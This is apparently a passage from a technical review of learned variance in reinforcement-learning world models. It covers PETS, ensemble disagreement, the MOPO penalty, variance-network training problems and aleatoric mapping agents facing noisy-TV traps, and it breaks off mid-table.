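On all four tasks, PETS matched the final performance of a standard method without a world model in fewer than 100 trials. The simulated physics is deterministic, and Chua and colleagues added noise only in separate tests, so the learned variance in the main experiments probably reflected mostly the model's own error. The variance is still useful for planning because it estimates how large the prediction errors are, whatever their cause.

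They also found that for states outside the training data, the predicted variance sometimes collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity. To prevent this, they gave the log variance an upper limit, s_max, and a lower limit, s_min:

s′ = s_max − softplus(s_max − s)

s″ = s_min + softplus(s′ − s_min)

Here softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(z)), which is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. An output well between the limits hardly changes, and one far outside them moves to the nearer limit. The network learns both limits, and a small penalty keeps them near the highest and lowest variances in the training data.

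The limits make extrapolation less extreme, but they do not help with absorbed error. In the half-trained corridor model, the learned variance of 25 comes from the training data, so it already falls within the limits. A badly fitted region can even raise the upper limit for all other inputs.

### Exploring where models disagree

One response to the warning about randomness is to reward only the disagreement among models. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) trained five models to predict features of the next observation and used the variance among their predictions as the intrinsic reward. Each model started from different weights and trained on a different random resample of the agent's data. The models had no variance output, which amounts to assuming the same fixed variance everywhere.

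In an unfamiliar place, the models have no data to make their predictions agree, so the reward tends to be high. In front of a noisy TV, each model learns to predict the average picture, so their predictions agree and the reward falls to zero, although each model's prediction error remains large. Work from 2021 and 2022 tested this reward directly against learned variance in environments with a noisy TV.

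In ordinary Atari games, which have little randomness, rewarding disagreement did about as well as earlier kinds of curiosity or slightly better. Rewarding the variance of the models' prediction errors did much worse, since two models can have equally large errors while predicting different things. The reward for disagreement doesn't depend on what happens next, so the agent can compute it before acting.

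Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, made more use of this last property. Their agent, MAX, plans sequences of actions that it expects to lead to disagreement. In continuous environments, its models do learn a variance with the NLL, and the reward measures how much their whole predicted distributions differ. For a single reading, if all models predict the same variance v, their formula reduces to

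reward = −log(average over all pairs of exp(−(μᵢ − μⱼ)²/(4v)))

When v is large compared with the squared differences between the means, this is approximately D/(2v). This divides the disagreement by the learned variance, so error absorbed into the variance lowers the reward. With the five means from 18 to 22 and a variance of 9, the reward is 0.103. If absorbed error raises the variance to 27, the reward falls to 0.036, although the means stay the same.

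Shyam and colleagues greatly reduced this effect for a different reason. They worried that an agent in a deterministic environment would waste effort on tiny differences between predicted variances, so they replaced each variance v with 0.9U + 0.1v, where U is the upper limit on the variance. With U = 30, variances of 9 and 27 become 27.9 and 29.7, and the rewards differ by about 6%. The reward is therefore close to what a fixed variance would give.

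On a chain of 50 states, MAX tried every possible transition in about 15 episodes, while two earlier methods had tried 40% of them after 60 episodes. Adding a state with random outcomes slowed MAX down, but it did not get stuck there. This test provides little evidence about learned variance, because its models predicted probabilities for discrete states instead of a Gaussian. MAX also requires a lot of computation. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) ran it with 32 models and found that, with smaller ensembles, it did significantly worse than the paper's own form of curiosity, whose reward does not require an ensemble.

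*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) applied disagreement to a world model that learns from images. Its agent, Plan2Explore, saves compute by training an ensemble of one-step predictors alongside a single large world model. The exploration reward is the disagreement among the predictors' means, which approximates how much the agent expects to learn. This reward does not include a learned variance. Plan2Explore explored without any external reward and then used what it had learned on 20 control tasks.

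*InDRiVE* (2025) uses a similar reward for a simulated driving agent. It applies a stop-gradient so that training the ensemble can't change the world model's internal representation. Such changes could alter the ensemble's disagreement for reasons unrelated to what the model has yet to learn.

### Learned variance as a penalty

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent must learn from a fixed dataset and can't try anything new. If it trains inside a world model, it may find actions that earn a high reward only because the model is wrong about them. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward:

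penalised reward = r − λu

Here r is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They proved that if u is at least as large as the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, and λ is large enough, an agent's total penalised reward in the model is no higher than its total reward in the real environment. An agent that does well in the penalised model must then do at least as well in reality.

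They had no such bound in practice, so they trained seven networks with learned variance, kept the best five and used the largest learned standard deviation among them as u. They acknowledged that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

This would be an odd choice if learned variance measured only noise. At the TV from earlier, the model is correct, so the theory requires no penalty, however noisy the screen is, but the learned standard deviation of 5 still penalises the agent. The theory does require a penalty in the corridor, where the model is half-trained. The learned standard deviation there is also 5, while the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the difference comes from absorbed error. Absorbed error therefore makes the penalty more useful. An exploring agent that avoided the corridor would lose a chance to learn, but an offline agent can't collect data there anyway and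 is safer avoiding it.

Yu and colleagues compared several penalties on simulated robots. In two tasks, the robot had to do something for which the data gave no direct example. A two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, had to jump after its data had shown only running, and a four-legged one, Ant, had to run at an angle after its data had shown it running straight ahead. The table gives average total reward and standard deviation over six runs:

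| Penalty | HalfCheetah running | Walker2d walking | HalfCheetah jumping | Ant at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Learned standard deviation | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| True model error | 6,984 ± 148 | not available | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |

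On HalfCheetah running, the penalties made the results more consistent but hardly changed the average. They made a very large difference in the two tasks that required new behaviour, where learned variance did somewhat better than disagreement, possibly because it includes error that all five networks share, which disagreement misses. But the gap between the two is about as large as the variation between runs with disagreement. In the jumping task, learned variance did slightly better than the true model error, so the scores are only a rough guide to how accurate a penalty is.

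The simulators also have almost no noise, which favours learned variance. In a noisy environment, learned variance would penalise the agent for randomness that the model already predicts correctly.

Later comparisons were less favourable to MOPO's penalty. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested several penalties and called MOPO's "Max Aleatoric", although Yu and colleagues had used it to estimate the model's error. Penalties based on the whole ensemble correlated best with the true model error, and a search for good settings mostly selected them. The search also varied the penalty's strength and how far ahead the model predicted, so the better scores cannot be attributed to the choice of penalty alone.

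Researchers have since used both approaches. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) keeps MOPO's method of training the agent and describes a penalty based on the largest disagreement between ensemble members. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still trains an ensemble with learned variance and carries the predicted variance of the next state through to the estimate of future reward.

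*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, says that methods like MOPO typically penalise epistemic uncertainty estimated by disagreement. The original MOPO instead penalised the largest learned standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) uses this original penalty and says that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains it.

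In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, for example, half of the data for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, came from a fully trained agent. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, MOPO scored 23.7, while imitating the recorded actions scored 111.9. The method MOPO is based on, which has no penalty, averaged 56.0, though its results varied widely.

### When every model makes the same mistake

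Disagreement measures how much the models' mistakes differ. It equals D, while their average reducible error is B² + D, so any error that the models share is missing from it. The corridor sensor shows how much this can matter:

| Five mean predictions | Average learned variance | Disagreement | True noise | Average reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 14, 15, 16, 17, 18 | 27 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
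| 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 25 | 0 | 9 | 16 |

The models disagree equally in the first two cases, but those in the second have nine times as much left to learn. In the third, the models agree, and the learned variance contains all of the reducible error. An agent that splits the uncertainty in the usual way would conclude that the corridor has 25 units of noise and nothing left to learn.

Different starting weights and random resamples of the data make the models differ by chance, but don't remove a limitation that all the models share. If every network is too small, too strongly regularised or only partly trained, each may miss the same detail, as the regularised networks in Jiménez and colleagues' example did. Training with the NLL can also make them all miss the same detail, because it gives less weight to points where a network's predicted variance is high.

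The models in an ensemble can also agree on inputs unlike any in their training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble to recognise handwritten digits and then tested it on letters. The networks generally disagreed more on images that looked unlike digits, and they disagreed least on the letter I, which looks like a 1. All the networks had learned similar features and generalised from them in the same way.

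Pathak and colleagues regarded some agreement of this kind as an advantage. They described a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys, whose movements are not random but are extremely hard to predict. An agent rewarded for prediction error might play with the keys forever. They expected disagreement to fall for difficult outcomes as well as random ones, so that the agent would move on. This is sensible if the models will never learn to predict the keys, but if they could learn with more training or a better method, the agent leaves too early and, because disagreement is low, gets little reward for returning.

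Adding more models of the same kind, for example going from five to 32, makes the estimate of D more accurate but still leaves out B². Models with different architectures or regularisation might make different mistakes, which would turn some of the shared error into disagreement. The ensemble would still miss any error common to all of them.

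## 2018 to 2020: first reports that variance networks train badly

PETS and MOPO both relied on learned variance successfully. In the same years, researchers using variance networks for other tasks reported that the networks were hard to train. They usually complained that the learned variance was too small, whereas absorbed error makes it too large.

### Variances close to zero

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2018), in *Student-t Variational Autoencoder for Robust Density Estimation*, found the problem in variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder that compresses each data point into a short code and a decoder that predicts the data point from the code. For continuous data, the decoder often outputs a mean and a variance, and training minimizes the Gaussian NLL plus a term that keeps the codes simple.

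A VAE trained on about 9,500 records of network traffic, each consisting of three numbers, had a very unstable training loss. The loss jumped sharply on the 983rd pass through the data, when it rose drastically for data points whose predicted variance was almost zero.

Variance networks train badly because the gradient for the mean is proportional to the error divided by the predicted variance, v. An error of 0.01 gives a gradient of 0.01 if v is 1, but 10,000 if v is 0.000001. *Variational Variance* (Stirn and Knowles, 2020) describes the variance output as controlling the learning rate of the mean. As the predictions improve, v falls and the steps get larger, but gradient descent normally needs shrinking steps to converge.

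Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, proved that the likelihood of a decoder with learned variance has no upper limit, and that useless models can reach arbitrarily high values. In their construction, the decoder's mean is always the same training example, and its variance shrinks to zero for some codes but not for others. The likelihood of that example then grows without limit, while the likelihood of the other examples stays above a fixed level. Setting a lower limit on the variance prevents this.

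*Re-parameterizing VAEs for stability* (2021) discusses a simple case, the corner pixels in images of handwritten digits, which are always black, so the variance there can shrink until it reaches the limits of the computer's number format. Decoders with a minimum variance trained stably and gave the best results. *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (2020) reports stable training without a minimum when all images share a single learned variance, but this model cannot represent one input as noisier than another.

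Takahashi and colleagues first tried adding a penalty proportional to 1/v. A strong penalty stabilized training but gave a poor fit, and a weak one left training unstable on three of their five datasets. They then had the decoder predict a distribution over possible variances instead of a single variance. Averaging the Gaussian over that distribution gives a Student-t distribution, which assigns more probability to large errors than a Gaussian does. On the three datasets where training had been unstable, the average log-likelihood of test data (higher is better) rose from −1.2 to 0.8, from 45 to 77 and from 16 to 70. It hardly changed on the other two, where the Gaussian decoder already trained stably.

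With a Student-t distribution of fixed shape, the loss for a very large error grows with the logarithm of the error instead of its square, so that error influences the mean less as it grows. This has the same drawback as Kendall and Gal's down-weighting.

### Underfitting and overfitting with the same loss

Suppose a model predicts a sensor reading at four positions in a corridor. The true means are 16, 24, 16 and 24, and noise adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability, so the noise variance is 9. The recorded readings are 19, 21, 13 and 27. For simplicity, the variance output has the same value at all four positions.

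| Mean prediction | Errors on the recorded readings | Learned variance | Expected squared error on new readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line at 20 | −1, 1, −7, 7 | 25 | 25 |
| True means | 3, −3, −3, 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Curve through every reading | 0, 0, 0, 0 | approaches 0 | 18 |

The flat line underfits, so its learned variance includes 16 units of reducible error, as in the earlier corridor example. The curve through every reading overfits. Its errors on those readings are zero, so the loss reduces to ½ log v, which has no lower limit, and training drives v towards zero. The model then predicts almost no error, but its expected squared error on a new reading is 18, with 9 from the noise in that reading and 9 from the noise it memorised in the old ones.

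The learned variance matches the errors on the training data, so it overestimates the noise when the mean has learned too little and underestimates it when the mean has learned the noise as well. The loss is the same in both cases. One network can have both faults, for example if it memorises easy regions and smooths over a difficult one.

Jordahn and colleagues call the second fault variance overfitting. They point out that once the errors are gone, the gradient for v is proportional to 1/v, so the variance shrinks faster as it gets smaller. In their 2026 experiments with large networks, they mostly did not see the other training difficulties that earlier papers described, but the learned variances fell almost to zero unless corrected with held-out data.

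Vanishing variance would also harm an agent that subtracts learned variance from its prediction error. In the corridor, an agent using the overfitted model would receive an average reward of 18 for new readings, all due to noise, so it could be attracted to noise again.

### Enough data for a mean but not for a variance

Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) began *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* with a one-dimensional problem. The outcome was x·sin(x) plus noise with variance 0.09(1 + x²), for x between 0 and 10. An ordinary network with outputs for the mean and variance learned the mean almost perfectly but badly underestimated the variance. Outside the training range, its mean predictions were poor, and its predicted variance did not rise to reflect this.

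Their first explanation is that the variance output needs more data than the mean output. A single observation gives some information about the mean, but none about the variance unless the mean is already known. With one reading of 19, the most likely mean is 19 and the most likely variance is zero. Networks usually train on small random batches, and a data point often has no close neighbours in its batch. Detlefsen and colleagues argued that such a point helps train the mean but provides almost no information about the variance.

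The second explanation is that dividing the mean's gradient by the predicted variance v gives more weight to low-noise regions. As Nix and Weigend had warned, it can also give too little weight to regions that the model has not yet learned.

Detlefsen and colleagues proposed four remedies and combined them in one model.

**Sampling by locality** draws a few random points and then several of each point's nearest neighbours, so every batch contains groups of similar inputs. Some points are more likely than others to enter a batch, so the method divides each point's loss by its probability of being included. This keeps the average gradient the same as in ordinary training, up to scale. Sampling this way makes the updates to the variance steadier, but it does not change the best variance for a given mean, n + b², so any error the variance has absorbed remains.

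Detlefsen and colleagues fit only the mean for the first half of training, with the variance fixed, and then alternated between updating the mean and updating the variance. Nix and Weigend's last phase, by contrast, trained both together. Detlefsen and colleagues reasoned that the variance can be estimated from one observation if the mean is treated as known. This works when the mean is roughly correct. If the mean is still wrong in some region, the variance output can grow to account for the whole error while the mean is held fixed.

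The squared error of a Gaussian outcome is smaller than the true variance about 68% of the time, so an estimate based on very few observations is usually too low. The network therefore predicts a distribution over the variance, which again gives the outcome a Student-t distribution.

**A return to high variance far from the data.** The model stores a set of points that represent the training inputs, and computes

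v(x) = (1 − w)·v_net(x) + w·v_far

Here v_net is the network's own variance, v_far is a high variance chosen in advance, and w depends on the distance from x to the nearest stored point. w is about 0.001 at a stored point and approaches 1 far from all of them, where the variance therefore approaches v_far. Detlefsen and colleagues copied this behaviour from Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose uncertainty rises to a set level away from the data.

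### Results that did not hold up in a second test

Detlefsen and colleagues also tested the model on more than 130 years of daily maximum temperatures from a weather station. Since each day of the year has over a hundred observations, they could calculate its variance directly and compare it with the learned variance. The ordinary network severely underestimated the variance, while the combined model had the smallest error of the methods tested.

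The combined model had the best log-likelihood, or tied for the best, on ten of 13 standard regression datasets. All the neural networks predicted the mean about equally well, so the improvement came from the variance. Detlefsen and colleagues also tested each remedy separately on four datasets. Sampling by locality and the distribution over the variance gave the largest improvements over the ordinary network, and combining all four remedies did better still.

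Stirn and Knowles later tested the combined model on ten datasets and got the opposite result. On all ten, an ordinary network with a learned variance did better. The table gives average log-likelihoods for four datasets that both papers used:

| Dataset | Ordinary network, Detlefsen and colleagues' test | Combined model, Detlefsen and colleagues' test | Ordinary network, Stirn and Knowles's test | Combined model, Stirn and Knowles's test |
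|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | −4.23 | −1.78 | −3.06 | −3.66 |
| Power plant output | −4.26 | −1.19 | −2.82 | −3.26 |
| Superconductors | −4.92 | −2.43 | −3.51 | −5.21 |
| White wine quality | −1.29 | 0.40 | −1.05 | −1.12 |

The ordinary network's results differ greatly between the two tests. In Detlefsen and colleagues' test on the power plant data, its root mean square error was 4.23. It would have scored about −2.86 with a constant variance of 4.23², so learning a variance made its forecasts much worse. In Stirn and Knowles's test, the ordinary network scored −2.82 and showed no sign of this failure. How badly a variance network trains evidently depends a good deal on training details.

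Stirn and Knowles also found that the code for the one-dimensional problem was missing a factor of ½ in the log variance term. Without this factor, the best variance is half the expected squared error. Restoring it greatly improved the combined model's variance estimates within the training range. The underestimates that Detlefsen and colleagues reported for this problem may therefore have come partly from the code, though their weather results do not depend on it.

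The method also has practical limits for world models. Detlefsen and colleagues warn that distances between data points often become unreliable in high dimensions, and images have thousands of dimensions. On their largest dataset, of about 515,000 points, the combined model took 41 minutes to train, mainly because of the search for neighbours, while the ordinary network took just over two minutes. An exploring agent keeps adding data, so it would have to keep updating that search.

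### Priors on the variance

Stirn and Knowles preferred a single change to the loss. Their network also predicts a distribution over the variance, but they add a penalty when it departs from a prior, a distribution describing which variances are plausible. The penalty stops the variance from collapsing to zero. In many Bayesian methods a large dataset eventually outweighs the prior, but here the prior keeps its influence because every data point has its own variance and penalty.

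The choice of prior matters. One version used the same prior for all inputs, an average of the distributions the network predicted for its training data. In a one-dimensional test, this made the learned variance almost constant, although the true noise varied widely. A prior that mixed several distributions, with weights that depended on the input, worked better. With trainable components, it had the best log-likelihood on five of the ten regression datasets.

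Their results for VAEs are more relevant to absorbed error, because they report the accuracy of the mean as well as the likelihood. The data were small images of clothing, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Decoder | Log-likelihood | Root mean square error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Variance fixed at 1 | −730 | 0.15 |
| Variance fixed at 0.001 | −1,452 | 0.09 |
| Learned variance | 2,154 | 0.25 |
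| Student-t | 3,135 | 0.29 |
| Takahashi and colleagues' penalty on small variances | 1,004 | 0.11 |
| Stirn and Knowles's trainable mixture prior | 1,153 | 0.10 |

The Student-t decoder had the highest likelihood and the least accurate mean, and its average images were unrecognisable. The mean squared error was nearly three times as high with a learned variance as with the variance fixed at 1, which shows that much of the error was reducible. The two methods that discourage very small variances brought the mean close to the best result but lowered the likelihood somewhat. A likely reason is that a decoder can reach a very high likelihood by predicting some pixels almost exactly, while a high variance reduces the penalty for its errors elsewhere. But the decoder's variance also affects how much information the codes carry, so these results do not isolate the effect of down-weighting errors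 where the variance is high.

Detlefsen and colleagues' model failed differently in this test. It learned to give full weight to the constant v_far, which was 10, even though no two pixel values can differ by more than 1.

### High variance where an agent has never been

A high variance far from the data is useful in forecasting, because predictions there are often wrong. Detlefsen and colleagues called their output predictive uncertainty, which combines noise with what the model has not learned, and expected their approach to be valuable in reinforcement learning. Its value there depends on how the agent uses the variance. MOPO's agent subtracts the variance from the task reward to stay close to its data, so a high variance on unfamiliar inputs makes the agent safer.

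For a curious agent that subtracts variance from prediction error, a high variance in unvisited places has the opposite effect from the one intended. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, an earlier version of their paper on noisy TVs, define the intrinsic reward as

r = e² − ηv

averaged over the components of the observation, where η sets how much variance to subtract. Take η = 1, and suppose that the agent enters a new room with a noise variance of 1 and a reducible error of 16. The average squared error there is 17:

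| Variance output in the new room | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0 (collapsed) | 17 |
| 1 (true noise) | 16 |
| 25 (return to high variance) | −8 |

In a familiar room that the model has fully learned, the average reward is 0. With the high variance, the agent therefore gets less reward for entering the new room than for staying, although the model could learn much more in the new room. If the agent stays away, it collects no data there and the variance remains high. A collapsed variance causes less trouble, because the agent still has a reason to enter. But the agent would also get a reward for entering a room with a noisy TV until the model had learned the noise there.

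When η is 1, an agent that plans inside its world model also could not tell in advance which room was worth visiting. The model's forecast of the squared error is v, so the agent's expected reward is v − ηv, which is then zero everywhere, whatever the variance output.

An ordinary variance network could produce any row of the table, because the loss does not control the variance at inputs outside the training data. The limits that Chua and colleagues put on the variance would not rule out the last row, since the training data may include a noisy TV with a variance of 25.

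In Detlefsen and colleagues' formula, w indicates how unfamiliar an input is, which is the information a curious agent needs. The agent could leave v_far out of the subtraction and treat a high w as a reason to explore. This would work for unvisited rooms if distances between observations are meaningful. It would not help in a room that the agent has visited often but not yet learned to predict, because there w is close to zero and v_net includes the absorbed error.

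## 2021 to 2022: subtracting learned variance from the curiosity reward

The reward e² − ηv comes from the aleatoric mapping agent (AMA), which Mavor-Parker and colleagues developed in 2021 and 2022. They wanted an agent that could ignore a noisy TV without training an ensemble. They argued that estimating epistemic uncertainty directly is still an unsolved problem for high-dimensional data such as images. So they subtracted the learned variance and treated the remainder as error that the model could still learn to avoid.

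The idea came partly from an earlier theory in neuroscience that the brain chemical acetylcholine signals how much uncertainty an animal expects. The results for artificial agents don't depend on whether the theory is true.

### Two outputs and a modified reward

At each step, AMA works as follows:

1. The world model takes the current observation and action. One output predicts the mean of each component of the next observation, and a second output predicts the logarithm of its variance. In most versions, the two outputs share the network's earlier layers.
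2. The agent acts and receives the next observation, which gives a squared error, e², for each component.
3. The agent computes its intrinsic reward from these errors and the predicted variances.
4. The world model trains on the new data, and a separate network, which chooses the actions, trains on the reward.

For a single component, the loss and the reward are

loss = e²/v + λ log v

reward = e² − ηv

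For a whole observation, each is a sum over the components. With λ = 1, the loss is twice the Gaussian negative log-likelihood without its constant. Mavor-Parker and colleagues took the loss from Kendall and Gal, left out a regularisation term that had not improved their results, and added λ. A smaller λ reduces the penalty for high variance, so the network predicts higher variance. The other setting, η, controls how much the predicted variance reduces the reward.

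### Where the reward settles

Mavor-Parker and colleagues do not work out what reward the agent gets once the variance output has finished training, but it follows from their loss. Suppose that the mean prediction is fixed and may still be wrong. The average of e² is then n + b², as before, and the average loss is

(n + b²)/v + λ log v

Its derivative with respect to v is −(n + b²)/v² + λ/v, which is zero when

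v = (n + b²)/λ

Putting this variance into the reward gives

average reward = (n + b²) − η(n + b²)/λ = (n + b²)(1 − η/λ)

The noise and the reducible error absorbed into the variance appear only as a sum, so they now affect the reward in the same way. If η is smaller than λ, the agent gets a positive reward for both, and a noisy TV can still trap it. If η is at least λ, the TV doesn't attract the agent, but neither do places where the model has a lot left to learn.

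In all the main experiments, η is at least as large as λ. The table applies their settings to the half-trained corridor (n = 9, b² = 16) and the fully learned TV (n = 25, b² = 0), before any clipping or normalisation of the reward:

| Experiment | λ | η | Average reward | Corridor | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy MNIST; Bank Heist with learned features | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mario, Space Invaders and Bank Heist with pixels | 1 | 2 | −(n + b²) | −25 | −25 |
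| MiniGrid | 0.1 | 1 | −9(n + b²) | −225 | −225 |

In MiniGrid, Mavor-Parker and colleagues clipped each reward to between 0 and 1, so a negative reward became zero. Clipping removes the penalty for entering the corridor but does not reward the agent for going there.

### Rewarding errors that exceed the forecast

If the variance output were always up to date, these settings would give the agent no reason to explore. With λ = 1 and η = 2, it would prefer places with little error of any kind, such as a blank wall. But AMA agents did explore in the experiments. Their positive rewards must have come from transitions where the predicted variance was too low for the error, either because the variance output had not caught up or because it had misjudged the error. (When η = λ, ordinary random variation also makes some individual rewards positive, but these average out unless the agent clips the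 negative ones.)

The error needed to earn a reward depends on the settings. With λ = 1 and η = 2, the squared error must be more than twice the predicted variance. With the MiniGrid settings, the trained variance output is ten times the average squared error, so a transition earns a reward only if its squared error is more than ten times the average for that input.

A new place can easily meet this condition. The agent has no data there, so the variance output extrapolates from familiar places, where errors are usually small, while the actual error is large. AMA therefore rewards errors that are larger than the model predicted. Such errors are a reasonable sign that the agent has entered an unvisited place, but a poor measure of how much the model has left to learn in a place the agent has already visited.

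Suppose that the variance output starts at 5 in both the corridor and the TV room, and λ is 1:

| Place and stage | Average squared error | Learned variance | Reward with η = 1 | Reward with η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, first visits | 25 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Corridor, variance has caught up | 25 | 25 | 0 | −25 |
| Corridor, mean has just improved | 9 | 25 | −16 | −41 |
| Corridor, variance has caught up again | 9 | 9 | 0 | −9 |
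| TV, first visits | 25 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| TV, variance has caught up | 25 | 25 | 0 | −25 |

At first the agent gets the same rewards in the corridor as at the TV. Then the model learns the corridor, but the variance output still reflects the old errors, so the reward there falls below the reward at the TV. The agent is penalised just after its model improves. In practice the mean improves gradually, so the penalty would be small if the variance output followed it closely.

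A variance output that learns slowly also has an advantage, because the reward for a new place lasts longer and the model has more time to learn the place. But the reward for a new TV also lasts longer. Hou and colleagues, who later used AMA as a baseline, list it among the methods that need a great deal of data.

### Noisy MNIST

The first experiment had no agent. It used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and a network had to predict a second image from a first. The second image was an exact copy of the first if the first was a 0, and a random digit from 2 to 9 if the first was a 1. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained one network with the squared error and another with the AMA loss, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

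The network trained with the squared error kept giving much larger rewards for random pairs than for copied ones. The AMA network learned to predict a high variance over most of the image that follows a 1, and its rewards for the two kinds of pair became equal. The researchers regarded equal rewards as success, because a model that can avoid noisy TVs "should eventually learn to compute equal intrinsic rewards" for both.

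An agent whose curiosity reward was zero for every pair would also pass this test. So would an AMA network that had never learned to copy the 0s, as long as its predicted variance matched its squared error on average. With λ = η = 1, its average reward would then be zero, whatever caused the error.

The copied pairs were also very easy to learn. Both networks had a direct connection from the input to the output layer, so they only had to pass the image through. The researchers chose the learning rate by hand so that the network learned to copy and gave sensible variances for the random digits. The experiment therefore shows that a variance output can learn the noise in an image well enough to cancel it. The test would have needed a third kind of pair, predictable but hard, to show that the reward remains where the model still has something to learn. A fixed rule that takes the network a long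 time to learn would be one example.

### MiniGrid

The next experiments used MiniGrid mazes with four or six rooms connected by doors. Each observation showed the part of the grid in the agent's field of view as numbers that stood for objects, such as a grey wall or a blue door. The agent could turn, move forward, pick up or drop an object, open a door, or choose an action called "done". In the noisy version, "done" replaced about half of the next observation with random whole numbers and had no other effect.

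Mavor-Parker and colleagues ran each method with five seeds, each with a different arrangement of rooms, and counted the different states the agent visited. Besides AMA, they tested plain curiosity, ensemble disagreement, an agent without an intrinsic reward and random network distillation (RND). RND trains one network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights, and rewards the agent in proportion to the prediction error. Because that output depends only on the observation, the error should fall for any observation the agent sees often enough.

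Without the TV, AMA and plain curiosity explored about equally well, and both did better than the agent with no intrinsic reward. With the TV, plain curiosity reached far fewer states, but AMA was almost unaffected. RND did well without the TV and poorly with it. Ensemble disagreement coped with the TV, as it did in Joseph and colleagues' later MiniGrid tests.

This is good evidence that AMA can avoid noise that the agent itself produces. The researchers tuned the learning rate and reward scale for both AMA and plain curiosity on the six-room maze. They based the tuning on the total number of states each method visited with and without the TV, and used different seeds for the final results. The settings were therefore tuned to this maze and this TV, but not to the particular room layouts in the final test.

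The states an agent visits are only a proxy for success at a task, so the researchers also tested whether wider exploration led to more external reward. They had to normalise the sum of the external and intrinsic rewards, instead of the intrinsic reward alone, to get agents that reliably returned to the goal.

### Mario and Space Invaders

For the video games, Mavor-Parker and colleagues adapted the code from Burda and colleagues' study. They gave the agent an extra action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph, tiled to fill the screen. They trained the agents only on unclipped intrinsic reward and measured progress by the external reward, which in Mario is equivalent to the distance travelled. They ran each method with five seeds.

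The paper compared AMA with plain curiosity about pixels, RND, ensemble disagreement and curiosity about inverse dynamics features. Inverse dynamics features are learned features meant to keep only information about things the agent can affect, so they should help an agent ignore a TV that is always on, but not one it controls.

Without the TV, AMA nearly matched plain curiosity about pixels, while RND and inverse dynamics features did better than both. With the TV, AMA did much better than all the other methods. The comparison with plain curiosity about pixels is the most informative, because the two methods used the same network apart from the variance output. The researchers tuned AMA by testing promising values from MiniGrid on the games, but kept the official implementations' default settings for the other methods. Tuning those methods more might have narrowed the gap.

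The TV trapped the ensemble, possibly because each random picture it shows becomes the input for the next prediction. Models that have all learned to predict the average picture should agree, but if the TV has enough different pictures, the models keep receiving inputs they have never seen and may disagree about what follows. RND has the same difficulty, since it cannot learn the correct output for a picture before seeing it. The researchers similarly suggested that both methods fail when the trap contains many novel states.

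A second test in Mario fits this explanation. The researchers replaced the photographs with uniform noise, in which every pixel has a random brightness, so the agent practically never saw the same picture twice. The ensemble did considerably worse than it had with photographs. AMA was again the only method that did not fail catastrophically.

In Mario, the AMA agent lost its motivation to explore after reaching its highest score, and the score then declined. Mavor-Parker and colleagues ran the other curiosity methods for longer and found similar declines. They attributed the declines to boredom, since prediction errors fall once an agent has explored much of a game. Plain curiosity has no learned variance to subtract, so error absorbed into the variance cannot explain its decline. Such error could still have contributed to AMA's decline, because an agent whose model had stopped improving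 would behave in the same way, and the two causes cannot be distinguished from the score.

### Bank Heist

The researchers added the TVs in all of these experiments themselves. Bank Heist, the game in which a curious agent repeatedly drives out of the maze to make the banks move, has a natural source of unpredictability. The agent also drops dynamite and cannot predict when it will explode. Mavor-Parker and colleagues measured exploration by the average number of pixels the agent's car covered per episode.

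An agent with plain curiosity about inverse dynamics features explored at first and then fell into the trap. When the researchers gave the model of those features a variance output and subtracted the variance from the reward, with λ = η = 1, the agent avoided the trap and explored more of the maze. This is evidence that the method works on learned features as well as on pixels. Most of the other methods also avoided the trap but did not explore especially well.

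The pixel version of AMA found that the police do not chase a car that robs no banks, so it could drive undisturbed through very long episodes. Two of its five runs explored well and two extremely well, but the fifth became "bored", in the researchers' words, and gave up exploring. Longer episodes also give the car more time to cover pixels, so these results partly measure survival. A reward that had fallen to zero or below everywhere could explain the fifth run, but the researchers did not examine the cause.

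In their conference slides, Mavor-Parker and colleagues recommend investigating how often noisy TVs occur in real applications. This matters for AMA because the agent subtracts variance even where there is no noisy TV. If noisy TVs are rare, the subtraction gives the agent little protection and may still reduce its curiosity.

### Changing the two settings

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also tested how sensitive the results were to η and λ. The two settings largely do the same job. If w = λv, the loss is equal to

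λ(e²/w + log w) − λ log λ

and the reward becomes e² − (η/λ)w. Since λ is fixed, the network should learn the same w that it would learn as an ordinary variance. The final reward then depends only on the ratio η/λ, although λ can still affect how training gets there. The following table arranges the Mario results by this ratio:

| η | λ | η/λ | Distance without TV | Distance with TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
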